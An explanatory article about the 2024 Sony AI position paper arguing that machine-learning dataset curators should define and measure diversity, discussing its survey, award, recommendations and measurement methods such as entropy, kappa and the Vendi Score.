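# "Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It": the 2024 position paper from Sony AI

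## What the paper argues and what its survey found

Machine-learning researchers train and test their models on datasets, large collections of images or texts, often labeled by people. Anyone who releases a new dataset has to explain why the field needs another one, and a common answer is that the new one is more "diverse". In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) argue that this answer is a claim about a measurement, even if the people who give it don't see it that way. They think a curator (the person or team that designs and collects a dataset) should define the word and give evidence that the finished dataset fits the definition. They presented their argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in July 2024 as a position paper, which argues for a view about how the field should work.

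Two of the four authors, Jerone Andrews and Alice Xiang, were at Sony AI when the paper came out. The other two, Dora Zhao and Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, had worked on it there before leaving, Zhao for a PhD at the Stanford AI Lab and Papakyriakopoulos for the Technical University of Munich. Sony Research funded the project. Nothing in the argument obviously serves Sony, though the one dataset the authors examine at length, Segment Anything, belongs to another company, Meta.

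### Diversity as something to measure

The authors draw on measurement theory, the branch of social-science method that deals with properties nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and socioeconomic status. Social scientists call these properties constructs.

Geographic diversity is also a construct, and Andrews used it as an example in AIhub's *Interview with Jerone Andrews* (2024). A team that wants a geographically diverse set of kitchen photographs must first define precisely what that means, for instance variety in the countries where the kitchens are. This step is called conceptualization. In the next step, operationalization, the team chooses an indicator, which is something observable that stands in for the construct, and a way of collecting photographs to go with it. Andrews suggests the number of countries in the dataset as the indicator.

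If the count comes to 40, the team can repeat the collection a week later and check whether the result is close to 40. This tests reliability, the consistency of a measurement when someone repeats it. Validity, the extent to which a measurement captures the intended construct, is harder to establish. The team could get 40 every time and still miss what it had in mind, for instance if all the kitchens belonged to international hotels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same theory to language models that grade other models' output, lists seven parts of validity. Zhao and colleagues use two: whether different measures of one construct agree, and whether measures of unrelated constructs stay unrelated.

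Machine learning researchers were already using this vocabulary before 2024. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) had used constructs, reliability and validity to sort out disputes about what "fairness" means in computational systems, and other researchers had asked whether benchmarks for stereotyping in language models really measure stereotyping. Zhao and colleagues extend this work by treating the data collection process itself as the measurement to validate. A list of search terms or a set of instructions to photographers becomes a measuring instrument, which reviewers can assess as they would a questionnaire. In the AIhub interview, Andrews said that reviewers of dataset papers should look at the curators' whole process, rather than mostly at the end product as they do at present.

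"Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It" does not propose its own definition of diversity. Curators can choose any definition, as long as they justify it and stick to it. The framework therefore works for both crowd photographs and legal texts, but this openness also limits what it can rule out. The paper also advises curators to think about the categories they use, such as binary gender. Still, a curator who picks a narrow definition, defends it and measures it well has followed most of the paper's recommendations, even if someone else would have wanted a different kind of variety.

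### How the survey worked

To show that the field has a problem, the authors surveyed papers that introduce datasets. They covered the main venues in computer vision (CVPR, ICCV and ECCV), natural language processing (ACL Anthology conferences), machine learning (NeurIPS, including its datasets and benchmarks track) and fairness (FAccT and AIES), up to September 2022. They searched titles and abstracts for words beginning with "divers" or "bias", kept the papers that introduced new datasets or annotations, and screened those by hand for relevance. They then randomly sampled 135 image and text datasets from those that remained.

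Zhao, Andrews and Papakyriakopoulos then read the paper for each of the 135 datasets and recorded, among other things, whether it defined diversity concretely, gave a reason for wanting it, and discussed the drawbacks of the collection method. They also sorted the datasets by what the curators seemed to mean by "diverse" and arrived at five meanings.

Composition diversity is by far the most common type, with 58 datasets. It covers variety in what each image or text contains, such as objects, backgrounds, camera angles or languages. For example, the curators of Nutrition5k, a set of food images, advertised a "wide variety of ingredients, portion sizes, and dish complexities". Source diversity (26 datasets) is variety in where the data come from, whether websites or countries. Domain diversity (18) is variety of topic, as in a collection of scientific papers from 19 academic disciplines. Subject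 diversity (16) is variety among the people who appear in the data, for example in their gender, age or skin tone. Annotator diversity, variety among the people who label the data, appeared in only two datasets. The curators of one, a text dataset on online misogyny, recruited annotators of different genders, ages, occupations and regions.

A dataset can fall under more than one meaning of diversity. Some fall under none, because their curators wanted to reduce bias or make a later application fairer. For four datasets, the authors could not find any specified meaning.

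The survey's most useful result is probably its count of how many datasets use "diversity" in each sense. Outside machine learning, the word mostly brings people to mind, but only about one in eight of the surveyed datasets used it to describe the people in the data. Two abstracts can both describe a dataset as diverse when one is referring to weather conditions and the other to skin tone. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) starts from the survey's five meanings of diversity and then covers only two, the content of the data and the demographics.

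### What the figures count

"Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It" reports six main figures, some of which are easy to misread. The third column below gives the fraction that fits each figure. The paper does not state the denominators for the first and fifth rows, so those fractions come from the ticks in its appendix.

| Reported figure | What it counts | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 52.9% | Datasets whose curators explain why the data need to be diverse | 54 of 102 |
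| 40 datasets | Papers whose primary contribution is the dataset, with no new model, task or algorithm | 40 of 135 |
| 74.8% | Datasets whose curators discuss neither the drawbacks of their collection method nor the alternatives | 101 of 135 |
| 56.3% | Datasets whose curators describe how they checked quality | 76 of 135 |
| 36.8% | Datasets with details on annotation quality, such as annotators' training, attention checks, pay and the rules for rejecting their work | about 35 of 95 |
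| 48.5% | Datasets whose curators benchmark the performance of a newly proposed model | unclear |

The 52.9% figure is the share of curators who say why they want diversity, not the share who define it. The authors coded definitions separately, using a fairly strict test. A definition had to be explicit, list the specific aspects that vary, and stay the same throughout the dataset's paper. Although the lack of definitions is their central complaint, the authors give no percentage in the text for how many datasets met this test. The ticks in their appendix add up to roughly 55 of the 102 datasets that claim diversity, or a little over half.

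Nearly half of the claims still lack a usable definition. That is bad, but it is a milder finding than the one Andrews gave AIhub, which was that the term was "rarely clearly defined or measured in a consistent manner". Andrews may well be right about measurement, but the published coding has no column for it.

The 48.5% figure counts papers that include a benchmark, whether or not they offer it as proof that the data are diverse. "Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It" presents the figure under the heading of overreliance on downstream evaluation, meaning that curators point to a model's good scores when they should be examining the data. The worry is legitimate, because a model can score well by picking up accidental patterns in the data. But many of the surveyed papers introduce a model along with the dataset, and their authors would benchmark it whatever they thought about diversity.

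The figure of 40 standalone papers partly explains the others, because curators have less room to describe how they collected a dataset when its paper also introduces a new model or task. Zhao and colleagues looked at 21 datasets that researchers had gathered directly in the real world, for instance by driving a car with cameras through a city. They found that 13 lacked basic information about where and when the data was collected and who collected it.

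### The survey by its own standards

The survey itself measures an abstract property, roughly the quality of documentation, so readers can hold it to the same standards the paper sets for others.

The survey does poorly on reliability. The three coders all coded the same three datasets, compared their answers and refined their definitions. Then they divided the other 132 among themselves, with one coder per dataset. They don't report how often they agreed, even on the first three, although they recommend in the paper that curators of image datasets publish this kind of statistic for crowdsourced labels. Deciding whether a definition is "concrete" takes judgement, and judging ten of 102 datasets differently would move a percentage by almost ten points.

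The coding also shows signs of inconsistency. The paper uses SynthBio, a set of synthetic biographies, as its text example of subject diversity because the curators balanced gender and nationality. But the summary table marks it "NA", the code for datasets that focus on bias and not on diversity. ObjectNet, FreiHAND and Gender Shades have the same conflicting codes. The number of real-world datasets is also given as 21 in the main text and 20 in the appendix. A second coder would likely have caught these small errors.

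Zhao and colleagues introduce all 135 datasets as "presented as being more 'diverse'", but their NA marks indicate that 33 of them, almost a quarter, concern only bias. The keyword search included these because it accepted either word. Zhao and colleagues criticise curators for conflating bias and diversity, and to their credit they leave the 33 out when they calculate how many curators justify diversity, but they don't tell the reader.

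The more serious doubt is about validity, because the coders counted only what appeared in the body of each paper. They excluded appendices and datasheets, which are separate documents that record how a dataset came about. Conference papers have page limits, so authors tend to move details such as annotator pay and quality checks to an appendix. The 56.3% and the 36.8% therefore measure what curators reported in the main text, and they probably understate what curators documented overall. The authors' own case study shows how much this can matter, since they praise Segment Anything for its documentation and quote from its datasheet.

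*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a later and larger review, had some of the same problems. It examined the validity of 445 language-model benchmarks, using a language model for the preliminary screening. It reports that the scale of the work limited the number of reviewers per paper, which made the reviews less robust. Zhao and colleagues describe their own procedure openly enough for a reader to see the weakness, but they do not call it a weakness.

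The finding on collection methods looks safe because a few miscoded papers could not overturn a figure of three quarters, unless curators routinely leave such discussion to the appendix. The taxonomy also holds up, since it depends more on the meanings existing than on the exact counts. The figures near one half are rough, and the difference between 53% and 56% is too small to rely on. The survey covers only papers from September 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released, so it doesn't show how curators behave now.

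### The award

ICML's programme lists Zhao and colleagues' paper as an oral presentation and marks it "Best Paper". It was one of ten papers to win that award, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024), and one of two position papers among them. The other was about privacy and the use of public data in training.

ICML had a separate track for position papers for the first time in 2024. In *ICML 2024*, the programme chairs, Kolter, Heller and colleagues (2023), explained that many of the field's most important discussions were taking place outside traditional technical papers. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 75 position papers and more than 2,600 main-track papers. Two position papers and eight main-track papers won awards. The rate was much higher for position papers, but two awards are too few to show whether they were judged more leniently.

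ICML 2024 judged position papers by their own criteria. Wagstaff (2023) asked for a clearly stated position on an important topic, supported by reasoning and evidence, in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* and a follow-up message to the same list. Papers also had to be well written, engage with the relevant literature and be likely to start a useful discussion. ICML (2024) told reviewers not to comment on whether they agreed with the position. On its review forms, the top score of "award quality" meant an outstanding and exceptionally clear argument about a timely, urgent issue for position papers, and a "technically flawless paper" with exceptionally strong evaluation and reproducibility for the main track.

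These forms guided the reviewers and give a fair idea of what the award means, though the award committee may have weighed other things. The award is good evidence that experts found the argument clear and the problem important. It is weak evidence that the survey's percentages are right, because the position form asked only whether reasoning and evidence supported the position and, unlike the main-track form, had no separate score for the soundness of the research methods. Sony AI wrote in *Ushering in Needed Change in the Pursuit of More Diverse Datasets* that the award underscores "the critical importance of diversity in machine learning datasets". The paper instead argues that people who call a dataset diverse should provide evidence, and it leaves open how much diversity any given dataset needs.

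By 2025, position papers had their own prize instead of competing with other papers for the same one, as AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025) shows. ICML had also added a criterion since 2024 that requires position papers to describe and address alternative views. Zhao and colleagues discuss some difficulties with their proposal, including the extra work for curators, but they were not required to respond to the view that the whole approach is mistaken.

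## Defining diversity and choosing what to measure

Zhao and colleagues recommend that curators write down a definition of diversity before deciding what to count. Curators should make the definition concrete, build it on earlier literature, and reflect on what it legitimizes. For the indicators, the paper recommends selecting the variables that matter, stating how each one is defined, questioning the labels, and justifying the collection method.

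### Writing the definition

The first recommendation matters because similar phrases can have quite different aims. Zhao and colleagues compare two video datasets. "Diverse scenarios" in one referred to objects, surfaces and whether a scene was indoors or outdoors, while "diverse social scenes" in the other referred to people, cultures and places such as kitchens and restaurants.

*Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* gives the geographic diversity of Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of household items from 404 homes in 63 countries, as an example of a definition that works. In *The Dollar Street Dataset*, Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues explain that earlier image collections lean toward America and Europe, and that models do worse on images from elsewhere. Readers can therefore check whether Dollar Street fixes this problem. By its creators' own counts, about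 four fifths of the images come from outside Europe, the United States and Canada, so it does correct the imbalance between countries. Coverage within each country is thin, however, averaging six or seven homes.

Casual Conversations is the best example of the second recommendation, to build on earlier work. Facebook made this set of about 45,000 videos of 3,011 paid participants in five US cities to test whether vision and audio models work equally well for different people. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) labeled apparent skin tone instead of ethnicity. They argued that raters may have unconscious biases about ethnic groups, and that African and African-American people can look alike yet fall into separate racial categories. FairFace's curators had argued against using skin tone in their earlier face dataset because it captures only one dimension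 and changes with the lighting. Hazirbas and colleagues answered that they had about 15 videos of each person in varied light, so raters didn't have to judge from a single picture.

They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by its reaction to ultraviolet light. They admit that three of the types cover white skin, two cover brown skin and only one covers black skin, and they cite research that calls the scale unreliable. They used it anyway because it is common, and published all six types so that others could regroup them. This is good disclosure, but it doesn't fix the scale, because a model could fail on the darkest skin within the last type and nobody could tell from the labels.

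The third recommendation is about reification, which means treating an abstract category as a real thing, as when people take an IQ score for intelligence itself. Zhao and colleagues worry most about demographic categories. A dataset with two genders reinforces the idea that there are only two, and racial labels can make social groups look like natural ones. Hazirbas and colleagues let participants state their own gender and added the option "Other", but conceded that their categories were still too simple. Only 0.1% of participants chose "Other", which is about three people, too few to measure a model's accuracy on that category.

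Reification can also affect a category as ordinary as "English-speaking". Derczynski, Bontcheva and Roberts (2016) collected tweets in *Broad Twitter Corpus* for training software that finds names of people, places and organizations. To cover the variety of English, they took tweets from the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland, Canada and Australia. They explain in a footnote that they left out countries such as Botswana and Singapore because they could not reach enough crowd workers there. Zhao and colleagues object that this confines the corpus to a Western view.

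"Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It" is right about the result, but the curators, Derczynski and colleagues, had a better reason than convenience. They found that workers spotted more names in tweets from their own country, so they sent regional tweets to workers in the same region. Without Singaporean workers, tweets from Singapore would probably have had worse labels. The curators could still have narrowed their claim to the six countries they covered.

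Zhao and colleagues also warn against confusing diversity with a lack of bias. In their example, curators of text summarization data collected articles from many news publications to reduce a bias toward summaries that copy from the article. If journalists at all of these publications write summaries the same way, adding publications makes the sources more varied, but the bias remains.

### Choosing the indicators

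A definition such as "variety across writing styles" leaves open whether to count genres, narrative elements or levels of readability. No dataset can vary along every axis, so Zhao and colleagues tell curators to pick the variables that matter for the task and to explain what they left out. They praise iNat2021, a dataset of wildlife photographs, for doing this. Its curators included only species "observed 'enough' times by 'enough' people" within one year, and acknowledged that their reading of "enough" was arbitrary. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (2021) reports that this left 10,000 species with at least 152 training images each. The threshold makes the dataset usable for training, but it excludes species that people rarely photograph.

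Curators should also say how they define each indicator. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with weather, for which MOTSynth has nine categories and JHU-Crowd only three. These counts are not directly comparable because the categories do not match. *MOTSynth* (2021), which presents synthetic videos of pedestrians made with the game Grand Theft Auto V, lists clear, extra sunny, cloudy, overcast, rainy, thunder, smog, foggy and blizzard. JHU-Crowd, a set of 4,250 crowd photographs, has categories only for bad weather. Sindagi, Yasarla and Patel (2019), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Crowd Counting*, count 151 images with rain, 190 with snow and 175 with fog or haze. If we merge rain with thunder and smog with fog, MOTSynth also has three kinds of bad weather, roughly the same as those in JHU-Crowd. Most of the apparent gap comes from how finely the curators divided weather into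 categories.

The weather labels also show why curators should question their taxonomies. "Extra sunny" appears in another dataset made with the same game, so it is probably one of the game's settings, and the curators may not have asked whether it differs enough from "clear" to matter. Questioning the taxonomy is more important for offensive language. Some curators have collected offensive texts by searching for slurs and swear words. This misses insults that contain neither and can include harmless uses of words that are offensive only in some contexts.

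Zhao and colleagues make a similar criticism of YASO, a dataset of 2,215 sentences from online reviews. For each word or phrase that a reviewer might have feelings about, 7 to 10 crowd workers judged whether the sentiment was positive, negative, mixed or absent, and the majority answer became the label. The curators also included test questions with known answers and excluded workers who did badly on them. The criticism is that sentiment is a matter of opinion, so majority votes hide disagreement and the test questions may remove people who read a sentence differently from the curators.

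This is a fair worry about sentiment labels in general, but it applies less to YASO. Orbach, Toledo-Ronen and colleagues (2020), in *YASO*, wanted variety in the products and services reviewed, and Zhao and colleagues themselves classify the dataset under source diversity. The test questions came from cases where two of the curators agreed or where earlier workers had been unanimous, which should have kept most debatable sentences out of the test. Orbach and colleagues also published the raw vote counts, so users can recover much of the disagreement, but not the opinions of anyone the test excluded. A curator who wanted a variety of opinions would need a different design.

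The last recommendation is to justify the collection method, since each method distorts the data differently. Web searches tend to return typical pictures of a thing. Sindagi and colleagues searched for terms such as "crowd" and "crowd+marathon", and only 12% of their images showed bad weather, even though they took special care to include it. In a game engine, curators can control the weather, and the makers of MOTSynth randomized it, but a rendered blizzard may not look like a real one. Without ranking the methods, Zhao and colleagues ask curators to explain why their method suits their definition of diversity and to report what they tried without success.

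### Why a larger dataset may not be a more diverse one

Many curators treat size as a route to diversity. In a crowd-counting paper, Sindagi and colleagues wrote that "such a large number of images results in increased diversity" of backgrounds, crowd sizes and scenarios. Zhao and colleagues quote this line as a typical mistake and reply that scale does not automatically produce diversity. Sindagi and colleagues themselves give a good counterexample, noting that some older datasets have plenty of images but little variety because the images are frames from a few surveillance videos.

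*We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (Nguyen and Ploeger, 2025) explains more exactly when a larger dataset is more diverse, using three components of diversity borrowed from ecology. Richness is the number of categories, evenness is how equally the data are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. More data usually increases richness, or at least does not reduce it, but it does not necessarily increase evenness and can make an imbalance worse.

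Suppose dataset A has 1,000 images, 100 from each of 10 countries. Dataset B has 10,000 images from 20 countries, but 9,050 come from one country and only 50 from each of the other 19. B is ten times as large and twice as rich. To take evenness into account as well, a curator can calculate the Shannon entropy of the distribution,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of images from country i. The exponential of H is the effective number of countries: how many equally represented countries would produce the same entropy.

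In A every share is 0.1, so H = ln 10 and the effective number is 10. In B the dominant country has a share of 0.905 and adds about 0.090 to the entropy. The others have shares of 0.005 each and together add about 0.503. The total is 0.594, so the effective number is e^0.594, or about 1.8. By this measure B is less diverse than a dataset split equally between two countries.

| | A | B | B cut to 50 images per country |
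|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Countries (richness) | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Effective number of countries | 10 | 1.8 | 20 |
| Countries divided by images | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.020 |

The last column shows how B's size can be useful. Deleting 9,000 images from the dominant country leaves a dataset as small as A and twice as diverse. B's size helped in finding 20 countries, but someone still had to balance the images across them. iNat2021 has a similarly balanced smaller version, with exactly 50 training images for each of the 10,000 species. It has about a fifth of the training data, and its effective number of species is 10,000, the maximum possible.

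By the same calculation, Dollar Street has an effective number of about 40 countries out of 63, based on the image counts that Gaviria Rojas and colleagues publish, which range from 45 for Canada to 4,704 for India. The Broad Twitter Corpus is less even across years than Dollar Street is across countries. Derczynski and colleagues describe a six-year period, but about 95% of the tweets in their yearly breakdown date from 2012 and 2014, so the effective number is 2.2 years.

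The effective number is highest when every country has the same share, which is not always what a curator wants. A dataset meant to mirror the world's population, for example, should have far more homes from India than from Denmark. The effective number also doesn't account for disparity, so ten neighbouring countries score the same as ten on different continents if their shares are the same.

Some measures of disparity depend on dataset size. Many disparity measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to each image or text so that similar items lie close together. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) points out that several of these measures add up distances over all items or pairs, so their scores grow with the dataset and are not comparable between datasets of different sizes. A curator using one of them could make a dataset look more diverse just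 by adding items similar to those already in it.

Researchers in language processing mostly measure richness and disparity. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 papers from January 2019 to July 2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. Of the 269 relevant papers, 188 quantified diversity, using about 80 measures under more than 100 names. Researchers counted categories (richness) in 78 papers and averaged the distances between pairs of items (disparity) in 52. They used entropy in 21 and a pure measure of evenness in only 3. The survey found no measure that combined disparity with richness or evenness.

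Another 43 papers used measures related to the type-token ratio, which divides the number of categories by the size of the dataset (last row of the table). Estève and colleagues doubt that this ratio measures diversity.

Evenness may seem neglected partly because researchers describe it in other terms. When Estève and colleagues checked 100 more papers, they found researchers who cared whether their classes were balanced but never connected this to diversity. The survey also covers only language research, so image researchers may have different habits. Even so, a field that mostly counts categories will tend to favour datasets like B.

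### Leaving the definition open

Zhao and colleagues let curators choose their own definition of diversity, and it is hard to see how they could have prescribed one. Evenness across skin tones, for example, is a sensible measure for images that test a face detector but is irrelevant to wildlife photographs. Estève and colleagues support this freedom with a stronger argument, taken from Sarkar's work on diversity across ecology, culture and language, that the reason for valuing diversity should determine how to measure it. In the papers they surveyed, however, most researchers who favoured diversity gave no reason.

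Explicit definitions make datasets easier to compare, as Zhao and colleagues expect, but only up to a point. A reader who knows that one team counted countries and another counted income groups will avoid a false comparison, but still can't say which dataset is more diverse. Nguyen and Ploeger mention a language benchmark whose creators said it covered "a diverse range of text genres", while critics called it "hardly diverse". Clear definitions would show what the two sides disagree about, but not who is right. Confusion over definitions has also continued since 2024, and *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* notes that it is still not always clear which one a paper uses.

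Ecologists have had a similar problem. In 1971 Hurlbert complained that they had defined species diversity in so many ways that it had become a "nonconcept". According to Estève and colleagues, a growing consensus later formed around Hill numbers, a family of measures that includes the effective number. Ecologists could agree to use these measures to turn counts into a score and still disagree about which organisms to count.

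Curators could likewise keep their own definitions but publish the number of items in each category, as the makers of Dollar Street did, so that anyone could calculate richness and evenness. Zhao and colleagues do not ask for this. Nguyen and Ploeger observe that Zhao's team says more about building a dataset than about measuring its diversity, which seems right. Estève and colleagues go further and ask authors to state what their items and categories are, which components their measure covers, and why they chose it.

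A standard score would tempt curators to maximize it. Nguyen and Ploeger warn against optimizing a diversity metric blindly, because other qualities, such as the relevance of the texts, can suffer. Deleting nine tenths of the images in dataset B, for example, can raise its score from 1.8 to 20. That would be sensible for a test set meant to cover 20 countries equally, but it would waste useful data for a model that people will use mainly in the dominant country.

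## Testing whether the measurement is reliable and valid

A curator who has defined diversity and chosen good indicators can still collect labels that others would not reproduce, or a dataset that varies in the wrong way. Zhao and colleagues recommend two checks on reliability (agreement between annotators, and repeating the collection) and two on validity (convergent and discriminant). They give each only a paragraph or two, which makes some of the checks look easier to interpret than they are.

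### Agreement between annotators

Suppose two annotators sort 100 photos into "outdoor" and "indoor". Each marks 90 as outdoor, and they agree on 90 of the 100. That sounds good, but two people who each marked 90 photos as outdoor at random would already agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

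A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The low value is appropriate here. The annotators must have agreed on "outdoor" for 85 photos and "indoor" for only 5, so each labeled ten photos "indoor" but they agreed on only half of those. If the curator claims that the dataset covers indoor scenes too, that claim depends on the indoor labels. With an even split between indoor and outdoor, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

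In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, some text datasets came with a kappa or a similar statistic, but no image dataset did.

High agreement is the wrong goal when curators want a variety of opinions. The curators of the misogyny dataset, for example, presumably recruited annotators from different backgrounds because they may read the same post differently. As with YASO, keeping only the majority label would hide those differences. Zhao and colleagues say that agreement is useful when a task calls for one "objective" label but may be inappropriate when diversity means a range of perspectives. Nguyen and Ploeger add that majority labels can exclude minority views even in tasks that look objective, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

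Neither team says how to check reliability in that case. One option is to ask the same annotators again a few weeks later. If one calls a post misogynistic both times and another says both times that it isn't, the disagreement is stable and worth keeping. If both change their minds, the disagreement is mostly noise.

### Collecting the data again

Test-retest reliability is whether the same search would bring back the same mix of posts or photos. Kappa can't measure this because it applies to labels. A curator can check it by repeating the collection, as in the kitchen example. The idea is borrowed from education, where pupils take the same test twice.

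A sound method can fail a retest because the world has changed since the first test. For example, an election can alter the language people use on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't treat a failed retest as proof of a bad method, but they still recommend retesting because it reveals such shifts.

Timing can help to separate the two explanations. If the collection is repeated after a few days, any differences mostly reflect the method, but after two years they may also reflect changes in the world. Repeating a web search costs little. The makers of Dollar Street could hardly have sent photographers to 63 countries twice, but they could have repeated the work in two or three.

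Carefully repeating a dataset's collection procedure can still produce different data. One team built ImageNetV2 by following the procedure used to collect the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. According to Liu and He's *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), models were less accurate on the new images than on the old ones.

Categories also change. Many datasets borrow their racial categories from the US Census, which has revised them considerably. If a team recruited the same people again with a newer form, it might count more groups. Zhao and colleagues conclude that every dataset reflects the time when it was collected, and that researchers should work on algorithms that can handle such shifts rather than try to build timeless datasets. This is reasonable advice about models, but it doesn't help readers compare old and new claims of diversity.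 For that, curators need to publish the exact wording of their categories so that others can convert between versions.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Convergent validity is the agreement between different measures of the same construct. To test it, Zhao and colleagues suggest training a model on the new dataset and testing it on an older one with the same labels, or the other way round. If the model does about as well on the other dataset as on unseen data from the one it was trained on, they take this as a sign that the two datasets capture related kinds of diversity.

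Curators usually build a new dataset because they think the old ones aren't diverse enough. If models trained on either the old or the new data perform just as well on the other, the new dataset may not be any more diverse. If it is more diverse, models trained on it should perform adequately on the old data, but models trained on the old data should perform poorly on the new.

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) ran this kind of experiment on six image datasets. One of them, Caltech-101, showed cars mostly from the side, while another, PASCAL VOC, showed them from less typical angles. A classifier trained on PASCAL VOC to identify images containing cars scored 44.2 out of 100 on Caltech-101, but one trained on Caltech-101 scored only 19.5 on PASCAL VOC.

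Caltech-101 was an easier test for almost every model, so it is fairer to compare each classifier with the model trained on the same dataset as the test. Those models scored 96.9 on Caltech-101 and 35.2 on PASCAL. The PASCAL classifier reached 46% of that score on Caltech-101, while the Caltech classifier reached 55% on PASCAL, so PASCAL no longer shows the apparent advantage that fit the expected pattern.

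It reappears in a different task, drawing a box around each car. The PASCAL model reached 54% of the home score on Caltech-101, and the Caltech model reached 18% of the home score on PASCAL. Each test run had only ten cars, but Torralba and Efros averaged 20 runs and the gap is large. Curators who use this test should report all four numbers, with training sets of equal size, and preferably for more than one task.

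Showing that a new dataset differs from earlier ones doesn't show that it is more diverse. Liu and He trained a network to identify which of three large web datasets an image came from. All three were meant to be broad, yet the network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. When Liu and He randomly split a single dataset into pretend "datasets", the network could do little more than memorize images, so the real differences must come from how each team collected its data. Each team could truthfully say that its dataset is different from the other two, even though the three can't all be the most diverse.

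### Shortcuts

Discriminant validity means that measures of unrelated constructs should be unrelated. The position paper's first example is the Visual Question Answering dataset (VQA), which contains about 614,000 questions on photographs. Zhao and colleagues argue that if VQA's diversity lies in its types of question, that diversity should be unrelated to the gender distribution. This is true, but most datasets would pass such a test, and the paper's second example is more useful.

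Many VQA questions start with "Do you see a ...". *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that answering "yes" to all of them, without looking at the image or reading the rest of the question, gives 87% accuracy. The question writers could see the image, so they tended to ask about things in it.

Strictly speaking, this is a shortcut (an accidental pattern that lets a model score well without the intended skill) rather than a correlation between measures of two unrelated constructs. But the two ideas are similar, because the wording of a question in a vision test shouldn't give away the answer.

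Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers within each question, since balancing them only across the whole dataset wouldn't have solved the problem. Even if half of all answers were "yes", a model could still learn that questions starting "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time and that "Is the man standing" usually gets a "no". The researchers showed crowd workers 24 similar photos and asked them to pick one for which the same question had a different answer. The workers couldn't find one for 22% of the questions, partly because some questions, such as what color a banana is, rarely have a second answer.

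Benchmark results are weak evidence of diversity, although almost half of the surveyed papers include them. For example, the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge scored 60.4% on the original data but 54.2% on the balanced data. A model given no images had scored 48.2% on the original data, so much of the winner's score may not have depended on the images. As Andrews told AIhub, a supposedly more diverse dataset can raise scores by adding new accidental patterns.

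### Scoring diversity directly

Curators can also test convergent validity by comparing several diversity metrics on the same data. The one that Zhao and colleagues single out is the Vendi Score. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a matrix K with the similarity between every pair of n items, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. They divide K by n and compute the eigenvalues λᵢ of the result, which roughly describe how evenly the items spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of the entropy of these eigenvalues:

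VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

| Four images | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |
| Two identical pairs | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The Vendi Score generalizes the effective number of countries from the previous section. If images from the same country count as identical and images from different countries as completely different, dataset B scores 1.8 again. The Vendi Score also allows for partial similarity, so a pair of images with a similarity of 0.5 scores about 1.75.

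The user has to choose the similarity function, and the choice matters a lot. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (March 2026), Théo Sourget and colleagues compared three versions of the Vendi Score on handwritten digits. They made nine training sets. One had plain digits, four had digits each altered in one way (thinned, thickened, fractured or swollen), and four combined plain digits with one of the altered kinds.

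Each version ranked a different set first. On raw pixels, the thin digits came first, with a score of 38.2. The thick digits, which came last on pixels, came first on histograms of gradients, which capture the direction of edges. On features from Inception, a neural network for recognizing photographs, plain plus swollen digits came first. A curator could cite any of these rankings as evidence. Comparing the trained models' accuracy didn't help in choosing between the rankings, because models trained on each of the nine sets recognized digits almost perfectly.

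The second experiment used PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. Sourget and colleagues trained the same type of network on five selections of the images to recognize pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and tested every model on the same held-out images. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

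| Training set | Images | Pneumothorax cases | Vendi Score (Inception) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 86,460 | 306 | 5.24 | 0.796 |
| Women | 42,823 | 110 | 5.19 | 0.762 |
| Men | 43,625 | 196 | 5.07 | 0.813 |
| Philips scanner | 43,047 | 270 | 6.07 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner | 43,413 | 36 | 3.96 | 0.546 |

The Philips images had the highest Vendi Score in this version, but the model trained on them was the second worst. Training on men's images alone gave a better result than training on the full set, although the men's images scored lower on all three versions of the Vendi Score. The men-only model also performed slightly better on women (0.812 against 0.802).

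These results don't show that leaving women out is a good idea. The test set had only 77 cases, 27 of them in women, and the gap between 0.813 and 0.796 is about as large as the normal variation between training runs.

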